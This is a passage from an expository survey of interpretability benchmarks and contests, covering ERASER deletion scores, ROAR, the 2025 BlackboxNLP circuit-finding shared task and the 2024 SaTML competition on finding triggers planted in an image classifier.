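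They checked the key by deleting sentences from the passages. One of the two models was always nearly certain of its answer, so a deletion either reversed the answer or left it unchanged. Keeping only the key sentence preserved the answer in about 97% of passages, but deleting it reversed the answer in only about 62%. In the other 38%, the model still predicted that the passage contained an answer after the answer had been removed, so it must have been able to rely on something else. The key is therefore more objective than human marks, but it still partly describes what a model ought to use.

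### Deleting the words

Deletion can also replace the answer key altogether. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven collections of texts with words or sentences that people had marked, and proposed two deletion scores alongside the usual measures of overlap. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

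$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the words are gone, and sufficiency is the drop when only they remain.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a review is positive. The probability falls to 0.40 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

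The two scores detect different faults. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "beautiful" and the explanation highlights only "superb", that word alone may be enough for the model to reach its prediction, so sufficiency is good. But deleting "superb" leaves "beautiful", so the probability hardly changes and comprehensiveness is close to zero.

An organiser also has to limit the number of highlighted words, because highlighting the whole text gives perfect sufficiency and leaves the model nothing to use once the highlighted words are deleted. DeYoung and colleagues suggest allowing as many words as people marked on average. The organiser can instead delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, as they did for the film reviews below. Agreement with people is measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

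| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All four rows are for the same model. A contest scored on overlap would rank attention first and LIME third, but one scored on deletion would rank LIME first. Attention agreed most with people in five of the seven collections, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in six. On a set of common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random highlights did (0.544 against 0.594), but its comprehensiveness was three times that of random highlights. LIME scored highest on both measures in two collections, so the two kinds of score do not always conflict.

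ERASER calls its leaderboard a "results board" and gives no measure priority. It also makes the test texts public, partly because it treats the choice of measures as unsettled. A prize organiser would have to pick a measure and would probably want to keep the test texts secret.

The deletion scores also depend on the model's starting confidence. A model that starts at 0.60 can lose at most 0.60, while one that starts at 0.99 can lose up to 0.99. If every team explains its own model, as in the FICO challenge, overconfident models have an advantage.

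### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A review with its adjectives cut out is unlike the text the model was trained on, so the model's confidence may drop because important words are gone or because the text is strange. Hsia and colleagues exploited this difference by adding a detector for reviews with missing words. Researchers can intervene on a model's internal parts instead of its input, but swapping those parts out can also create unfamiliar conditions.

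Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be for photographs. Their network identified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, and most of the original fall occurred because they were unlike the images the first network was trained on.

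Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding the informative pixels. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features on top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone. On photographs, the three basic methods they tested did no better than choosing pixels at random, and only two methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly did better.

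The explanations describe the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. If accuracy holds up, that is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative. Suppose a model judges reviews by their adjectives and ignores the star ratings printed below them. An explanation that highlights the adjectives is correct. But once the adjectives are deleted, a retrained model will learn to read the stars, its accuracy will hold up, and the correct explanation will get a poor score. An auditor usually wants to know what a particular model does, but *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, concludes that ROAR mainly shows how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

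Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, at five levels of deletion and with five runs each, training 1,350 networks in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) uses ROAR to compare eight methods on a collection of small images, but not on ImageNet, the standard large collection, because of the number of retraining sessions required. In a contest, the amount of retraining would grow with every entry.

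Entrants could improve their ROAR scores without learning anything about the model. Song, Cha and Seo blurred importance maps from several methods in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop). Blurring uses only the map, so by a theorem of information theory it cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce distortions, the same two kinds improved the average score in 78 and 76 comparisons.

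Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so scattered deletions leave most of it in place, while a solid patch removes it. Song and colleagues showed this by deleting half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs without looking at any model. The retrained network still identified 71% of the birds when they deleted random pixels, but only 28% when they deleted one random rectangle. Under ROAR, the rectangle therefore counts as a much better explanation. Even among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in scores. The experiments covered only images, and the bias may take a different form in text.

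### Searching for the highest score

An entrant in a contest on highlighted words can also search directly for the highlights that score best. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why anyone who trusts a deletion score should use a method such as LIME, which measures importance differently, when a program can search for the best-scoring explanation. They call a metric solvable if such a search is possible.

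They used a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They searched for the word ranking that did best on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with each score averaged as words are deleted or inserted one at a time. An average sentence has 19 words, which can be ordered in more than 100 million billion ways. That is too many to try, so the program uses beam search. It tries each word as the most important one and keeps the best candidates, up to 100. It then extends each candidate with every possible next word, keeps the best 100, and repeats this until it has ranked the whole sentence. This works because the combined score is a sum with one term for each step, so the program can score an unfinished ranking.

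The search scored 0.720 on the target, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for random rankings. It took slightly less time than LIME. A version that kept only one candidate at each step scored 0.697 and was more than ten times as fast.

Zhou and Shah then tested whether the search had found good explanations or only exploited loopholes in its target metric. They scored it on four related metrics, on which it should do badly if it had overfitted to the target. The search came first on one, the share of words one has to delete before the prediction changes (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME), and did reasonably well on two others. Random rankings came first on the fourth, which Zhou and Shah consider flawed. They also shuffled the rankings slightly, because a ranking that depends on the model's abnormal responses to particular fragments should then score much worse.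 The search's advantage shrank a little faster than that of some other methods, but it stayed ahead on the main metrics.

The hardest test used models whose reasons were known. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels, so that the original words predicted nothing, and then planted clues. In one version they added a single word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end, depending on the new label. In another they added a short sentence. In a third they replaced common words throughout the text, for instance turning every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A model trained on such data has to use the clues to do well. The table shows what share of the clue words each method put at the top of its ranking. (Occlusion deletes one word at a time and notes the change in the prediction.)

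| Method | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The search, LIME and occlusion all found single added words perfectly. But the search missed about a third of the words in added sentences and 40% of the replaced words, and at least one older method did better on each. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a mismatch between the metric and the clue. If "the" signals one label and "a" the other, deleting "the" leaves a sentence with neither clue. Changing the model's prediction would require replacing "the" with "a", which neither deletion score does. When they added sentences for only one of the two labels, deletion produced a typical text of the other class, and the search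 was the best method, scoring 0.92 against 0.84 for LIME.

They think the tests largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law, and they recommend the search to anyone who needs to explain a model. If a metric really represents quality, they argue, there is no reason to avoid the explanation that maximises it. This is a fair challenge to researchers who report a deletion score as proof of faithfulness and then object when someone maximises it. But the results also show how far the score can differ from the truth. The search scored 0.720 to SHAP's 0.578 on the target, but 0.60 to SHAP's 0.65 on the replaced words.

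The search would spoil a contest even if its explanations are good. Once one team publishes such a program, the others can run it too, and any remaining differences will depend mostly on computing time. The organisers could have run it themselves without offering a prize. Holding the model fixed would stop tricks like the detector for missing words, but it would not stop the search, which does not change the model.

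Zhou and Shah see planted clues as a fundamentally different kind of test. The explainer has no access to the answer, just as a classifier has no access to the correct labels in its test, so it cannot directly search for the best score. But such tests cover only the kinds of reasons that a researcher knows how to plant. Zhou and Shah ultimately want people to judge explanations by measurable benefits in practical work, such as catching a model that relies on a spurious pattern.

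### Methods and metrics that disagree

A team that wants to avoid searching for scores still has to choose a method, and the methods often contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found conflicting results. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

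Krishna and colleagues turned such complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, which is 0.6 for two lists of five that share three. Stricter versions also require the same order or the same direction of influence. Tests of six explanation methods on four datasets confirmed that the methods often disagree. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on and how they usually settled such conflicts. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

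A prize could go to the explanation that most other methods support, since, as Madsen and colleagues note, a correlation between two very different kinds of method can count as evidence for both. But an entrant who supplies both the model and its explanation could produce agreement on purpose, because *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement while training a model.

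The metrics also disagree. The next table gives more of Zhou and Shah's results for the same model and sentences. The target is the metric that the beam search maximised. The single-deletion figures are correlations between a word's importance and the effect of deleting only that word. For the last column, Zhou and Shah put the words back in order from least to most important and checked how steadily the model's confidence rose.

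| Method | Target (higher is better) | Words deleted before the prediction changes (lower is better) | Single deletions (higher is better) | Insertions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
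| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Occlusion scores a perfect 1.000 by definition, because the metric compares occlusion's importance numbers with the same quantities occlusion uses to compute them. Zhou and Shah make the general point that for any method, one can write a metric that ranks it first, for instance by measuring how close other explanations are to that method's own. An organiser who picks a metric that resembles one entrant's method therefore largely decides who wins.

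Differences between benchmarks are just as large. LIME beat gradients on comprehensiveness in six of ERASER's seven collections, whereas gradients beat LIME easily in QUACKIE. The two benchmarks used different models, texts and numbers of LIME samples, so neither result refutes the other, but a team could truthfully call either method more faithful by citing the benchmark where it won. According to Madsen and colleagues, researchers who used different measures also reached opposite conclusions about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

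In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues still describe the choice of metric as contentious. They advise researchers not to rank methods by ROAR alone and to publish the smoothness of the maps next to the scores, so that readers can see how much of a method's lead might come from blur. Organisers can also run a simple check before a contest opens by entering random highlights, which would have won first prize in the insertion test.

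## Circuits scored by intervention in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task

Deleting words from a text can show which inputs a model relied on, but not what the model did with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation by replacing signals inside the model and watching how its answers change. In 2025, BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task that scored such work automatically. In one track, entrants looked for circuits, the components and connections behind a given behaviour. In the other, they looked for where a model represents a named variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

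The contest used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released the same year. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), gave teams about eleven weeks, from 14 May to 1 August. Four teams entered ten methods, according to the organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

### Models, tasks and hidden tests

The organisers required every team to explain the same models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They used a model for a task only if it got at least 75% of the answers right.

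The best-known task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Other tasks were adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The second track added a task on facts about cities.

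Teams developed their methods on public data, and the organisers scored them on private test sets. The names task had 1,000 private examples, with names that did not occur in the public data. The multiple-choice task had only 50, so small score differences on it mean little. Teams could submit to the leaderboard at most twice a week, which limited how much they could gain by trying many versions and keeping one that scored well by chance.

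### The faithfulness of one circuit

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. To test a circuit for the names task, the organisers pair each sentence with an altered one that has a different answer, such as "John". They run the model on the original sentence but replace the signals outside the circuit with those the model produces on the altered one. These replacements favour "John", but if the circuit performs most of the computation for the task, the original answer, "Mary", should still get the higher logit.

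Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the altered sentence's answer, averaged over the test examples. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ comes from the intact network and $m(\varnothing)$ from a network with every component replaced. The denominator is the part of the preference that the replacements can destroy, and the numerator is how much of it the circuit keeps. Suppose the circuit's logit difference is 3.3, the intact model's is 4.0 and the fully ablated model's is 0.5. Then

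$$f(C) = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80.$$

Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would get 0.5/4.0, or about 0.13, for doing nothing.

Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a score of 0.80 can reflect a large drop in relative probability. The whole model's logit difference of 4.0 makes "Mary" about 55 times as likely as "John", while the circuit's 3.3 makes it about 27 times as likely. The score can also exceed 1. Some components reduce the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out may have a larger difference than the whole model. If the circuit's logit difference were 4.7, its faithfulness would be 1.20.

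### Nine circuits and two summaries

Submitting the whole network as the circuit would always give a faithfulness of 1 but explain nothing, so an organiser has to reward small circuits. Because nobody knows in advance how small a good circuit can be, MIB tests nine sizes, which contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the network's connections. Teams could submit nine circuits or just an importance score for every connection, in which case the organisers built the circuits from the highest-scoring connections.

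Two metrics summarise the nine results. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.8 at every size has a CPR of 1.8 and a CMD of 0.8. The second method scores better on CPR because its circuits give more weight to the right answer, but worse on CMD because they behave less like the model.

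*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives formulas for both areas, which amount to weighted sums over ten sizes. If $f_j$ is the faithfulness at size $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, then

$$\text{CPR} = \sum_{j} w_j f_j \quad\text{and}\quad \text{CMD} = \sum_{j} w_j\,|1-f_j|.$$

The weight of a circuit size is half the distance between its two neighbouring sizes. The smallest and largest sizes have only one neighbour, so each gets half the distance to it. If the tenth size is the full model, the circuit with half of the connections has a weight of (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40%. The six circuits with 5% or less of the connections, which come closest to a compact explanation, together have about 7% of the weight. A method whose circuits recover nothing still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last stretch of the curve always rises to 1. Random circuits in the contest had CMDs of 0.68 to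 0.75. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object to this weighting and propose a logarithmic scale that gives small circuits more influence.

### Three teams on the circuit track

To measure exactly how much one connection matters, a researcher has to replace its signal and rerun the model, which is slow when a network has many thousands of connections. Most entries built on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate all these effects at once, or on EAP-IG, a more accurate version.

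Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, and their hybrid entry averaged the scores of four. A team led by Yaniv Nikankin left out connections that seemed helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another. It also reserved part of each circuit for connections that help the right answer. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output. The table shows private test results for the combinations that both of the first two teams entered.

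| Method | GPT-2, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen, multiple choice: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (existing method) | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| Stable connections | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

Arad and colleagues name no clear winner. They credit the hybrid with the strongest CPR scores and Nikankin's team with especially strong CMD scores. The CPR gains are large, but there was little room to improve on CMD. On the names task, Nikankin's team improved on EAP-IG's CMD by 0.01 for both models in the table, and the report gives no margins of error. On the multiple-choice task with Llama, the team's CMD was 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The path-scoring method's results also varied a lot, with a CPR on the names task of 2.24 for GPT-2 and 0.35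 for Qwen.

An overall prize would have needed a rule for missing results, because teams did not have to enter every combination of model and task. The hybrid covered three of the eleven combinations, and Nikankin's team covered nine. The organisers did not score computing time, so a slow method would have tied with a fast one that got the same results.

Two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were also on Nikankin's team. This is a less serious problem than it would be with a jury, because a program computed the scores and anyone can rerun it on the public test set.

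The two summaries also conflict more than the table shows. The total distance of a curve from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of its average from 1, so for any one set of circuits, CMD is at least $|1 - \text{CPR}|$ (apart from rounding). A CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43, yet the hybrid's CMD is 0.03, so the two figures must come from different circuits. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 picks the name would get different answers from the circuits that won on CPR and those that did well on CMD.

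Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR may help to find circuits that make the model perform well, while CMD may suit a researcher who wants to explain the model's whole algorithm, including its undesirable behaviour. Only the second use is close to explainability. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that Llama got 122 of the 586 public test questions wrong on the harder science task. A circuit that favoured the right answer on those 122 questions would gain CPR by departing from the model it is supposed to explain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a later method, Matryoshka Attribution, overshot the full model considerably on the names task, which raised its CPR score.

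### Interchange interventions

The second track started from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For addition, the hypothesis might be that the model computes whether to carry a 1 and then uses the result to get the tens digit. The organisers tested the hypothesis with an interchange intervention, which replaces the value of one variable with its value from another input.

An entrant claims, for example, that certain features of the network's internal signals hold the carry in addition. To test this, the organisers run the model on 27 + 15, where 7 + 5 makes 12 and the 1 carries, and overwrite those features with their values from 21 + 13, where nothing carries. They then check whether the model answers 32, which is the result of adding 27 and 15 without the carry, instead of 42. The faithfulness score for this track is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.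 A swap that merely breaks the model and produces some other wrong answer doesn't count towards the score.

An entry has a function that converts the network's signals into features, that function's inverse, and a list of the features that contain the variable. The best existing method, distributed alignment search, learns to rotate the signals so that a few dimensions contain the variable. The only team on this track, eight of whose nine members were also on the team behind the hybrid, added non-linear functions to this method. For facts about cities in Llama, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the average score across layers from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. For the carry, it scored 53, compared with 54 for the original method.

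The team's more complex version did about as well as the simpler one. Arad and colleagues warn against taking the complex version's scores at face value, because earlier research showed that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, by learning to compute it. The organisers ask for further checks that the features are in the model.

Comparisons between methods also depend on whether they use each method's best layer or its average across layers. On multiple-choice questions, replacing Llama's entire signal at the best layer changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time. This matches the best score of every other method, even though replacing the entire signal doesn't locate anything within it. Averaged over layers, full replacement scored 77% and distributed alignment search scored 94%, so the average separates the methods better.

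### The effect of the ablation

Before MIB, researchers chose their own ways to ablate a network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same procedure. Miller and colleagues then retested another group's published circuit for the names task in GPT-2. That group had replaced whole components with their average signals, at chosen positions in the sentence, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the typical result was well over 100%, and some other reasonable choices gave results below 0%.

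The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. In an invented example, the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original circuit matched the model on average, but it overshot on many individual sentences and fell short on others.

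Knowing exactly how a network works does not settle which ablation is right. Miller and colleagues used a tiny network that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". Researchers had built it directly from a program, so every step was known. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because the first test shows which parts respond to differences between inputs and the second shows which parts the network needs at all.

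MIB uses the same ablation for every entry, so entries compete on equal terms, but another ablation might have ranked them differently. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for such reversals in pairs of circuits of equal size. One score measured how closely a circuit reproduced the model's output probabilities. They checked it against the circuit's performance on new sentences, measured for most tasks by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new sentences in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test on a task about comparing years, with circuits they had edited themselves, the share was 4.4% when they replaced signals with those from other sentences and 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

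Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the altered signals, which make the remaining components work under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected reversals, 96 of the reversals disappeared. But their reference measure also ablates everything outside the circuit, so it isn't an independent check on how the intact model works. The experiment shows that two reasonable intervention scores often disagree, which is a concern for an organiser who has to award a single first prize. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several ablations instead of choosing one.

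Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether the model needs the circuit. Networks can contain backups that take over when a component is disabled, and GPT-2 has them for the components that normally supply the name in the names task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the two groups separately, the main group appeared much less important than its backups (0.14 against 0.74), because the backups compensated for its loss. Once they stopped other components from compensating, the main group appeared more important (1.16 against 0.60).

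They propose two further measures. The first is how much performance the model loses when only the circuit is ablated. The second subtracts from that loss the damage the ablation does to unrelated tasks. Their method does best on both, but this is weak evidence because they designed the method and the measures together. The method also beat Matryoshka Attribution on MIB's public tests as measured by CMD, which they did not design.

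### Incompatible circuits with perfect scores

Even if everyone agreed on the ablation and the measure, a perfect score might not identify the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

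A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. These are different algorithms that give the same answers, and an explanation of the network should identify which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to assign logical operations to all the neurons that agreed with those neurons' activity. They also worked in the other direction, as in the contest's second track, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for placements that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

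As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are tiny compared with even GPT-2, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. For now, the problem is a reason not to treat a CMD of 0.01 as proof that a team has found the mechanism, since a rival could submit an incompatible circuit with the same score. Choosing the smaller of two perfect circuits would break such a tie, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an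 explanation.

They also describe a more relaxed view that accepts several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the model. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour may not care which of two circuits is the real one if ablating either works, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model reasons in a forbidden way needs the right algorithm.

### The case for a public causal score

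Defenders of the benchmark can accept most of this and still prefer it to what came before. When seven research groups each test circuits in their own way, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better method or an easier test. MIB fixes and publishes the models, altered inputs, ablation and formula. Miller and colleagues had asked researchers to describe their procedures precisely, and a shared benchmark does this for everyone who uses it. Other researchers have used MIB. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes prompts from it and reports CPR and CMD to show that a new method performs about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

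The scores also measure causal effects. A circuit scores well only if the model keeps its behaviour when the rest of the network receives misleading signals, so a plausible explanation of the circuit does not raise its score. Because the organisers supply the models, teams cannot add a component that recognises the test, as Hsia and colleagues did with their detector for missing words. Teams can still search for whatever circuit scores best, but the private test sets make it harder to exploit quirks of particular examples.

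A meaningless explanation can still score well on a fixed test, and the workshop turned to this problem in 2026. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for the late October meeting in Budapest doesn't mention a new edition of the shared task, although the MIB leaderboard was to stay open. It announces a special track for papers that try to reproduce well-known results, and encourages them to include random baselines and test other models and datasets. To explain why, it cites findings that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

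An entry on the circuit track is a file of numbers, and teams did not have to say what any component does, so the shared task did not test whether anyone understands a circuit. Geng and colleagues count 963 connections in the published circuit for the names task, and most readers would learn nothing from a list of them. The researchers who found that circuit by hand also worked out roles for its parts, such as the "name movers" and their backups, but the contest did not score entries on explanations like these.

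## Planted faults as ground truth in the 2024 SaTML competition and its successors

In the 2025 circuit contest, the organisers could measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit kept, but they had no independent record of how the model worked. An organiser can create a small piece of such a record by damaging a network on purpose. In September 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a contest on a network that they had trained to make certain mistakes whenever certain things appeared in a photograph. They scored an explanation by how often people who saw it could identify what set off each mistake. (The French regulator had also hidden a known difference in one of its sealed boxes, but its jury gave no marks for finding it.)

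### A network with sixteen planted faults

The contest was part of the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It used a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "bullfrog" and "wallet". The organisers trained the network further on images, a small share of them doctored. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, but a trigger could now push it towards a wrong answer the organisers had picked at random.

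*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of trigger. A patch is a small picture, such as a green star, pasted onto the photograph. A style covers the whole photograph with a texture such as wood grain. A natural feature is an ordinary object in the scene. For example, when a photograph contains a fork, the network reports a cicada about 31% of the time. The organisers published four faults of each kind and kept four additional natural-feature faults secret.

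Developers usually look for errors with test images, but they will notice a fault like this only if those images include the trigger. The organisers therefore see searching for planted faults as similar to searching for unknown bugs in real systems.

Planting a fault also lets organisers test whether an explanation is both faithful to the network and understandable to people. They know that a fork causes the network to misclassify an image as a cicada because they planted that connection. An explanation would lead people to the wrong answer if it were persuasive but false, and would leave them guessing if it were correct but too hard to follow.

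Before the contest, Casper and colleagues used the patches to test 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They made the task easy by supplying images that showed the trigger, but most of the methods still struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Methods that construct an image of the trigger from scratch don't need such images, and nine of them provided the baseline that entrants had to beat.

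### Ten pictures and eight options

According to *Challenges and Prizes*, a page from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), an entry consisted of ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve public faults, a short description of the method, and the code. The organisers checked each entry's code and excluded results that the code could not reproduce. They then showed the pictures to 100 paid workers, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best entry would win $4,000, but only if workers picked the right trigger more than 49% of the time, the rate workers had reached with pictures from all nine earlier methods together.

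If a worker either recognises the trigger or picks at random, a score of 49% means that workers recognised it in about 42% of cases, since

$$0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.125 \approx 0.49.$$

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024), the organisers' report, features four entries. Yun's team won and set a new record. The team tuned an image generator to produce patches that push the network towards a wrong answer without resembling that answer. If the wrong answer is "frog", for example, a patch that looks like a frog would not show what else the network mistakes for one. The team also compared the faulty network's predictions with those of a clean one.

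Moore's team, from Carnegie Mellon University, came second. Its program first estimated the trigger, then used one model to describe the estimate in words and another to redraw it as a realistic picture. Nicolson, in third place, listed for each fault the five concepts to which the faulty network had become most sensitive compared with a clean one, and submitted no pictures. Tagade and Rumbelow came fourth with pictures that the network associated strongly with the wrong answer. They placed few restrictions on the pictures' appearance, because restrictions can add details that seem sensible but have nothing to do with the network.

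No entry beat another on every fault. Styles were the hardest. They fooled the network in 82% to 100% of test images, but neither the nine earlier methods nor the new entries reliably helped people to identify them. An average can hide this. If an entry led every worker to all eight patches and objects but left them guessing about the four styles, it would score

$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.125}{12} \approx 0.71.$$

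Such an entry would easily beat the record while failing completely on a third of the faults. The number of workers is less of a worry, because if the 1,200 answers for an entry are independent, the standard error of its score is at most 1.4 points. But that error reflects only the choice of workers, and a different set of twelve faults could have produced a different winner.

Entrants also knew all twelve triggers beforehand, because the organisers had published them. The code check would catch someone who pasted a fork into the pictures, but not a team that tried many settings and kept the ones whose pictures looked most like forks. Even an honest team would find it hard to ignore the published answers.

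### Four secret faults

The second contest removed this advantage. Teams knew which wrong answer each of the four secret faults produced and had to name its trigger. They could use any method but had only one guess per trigger. All teams that found a trigger shared the $1,000 prize for it.

| Entry | Place in the main contest | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | 1st | 4 of 4 |
| Moore's team | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
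| Nicolson | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | Not among the four | 1 of 4 |

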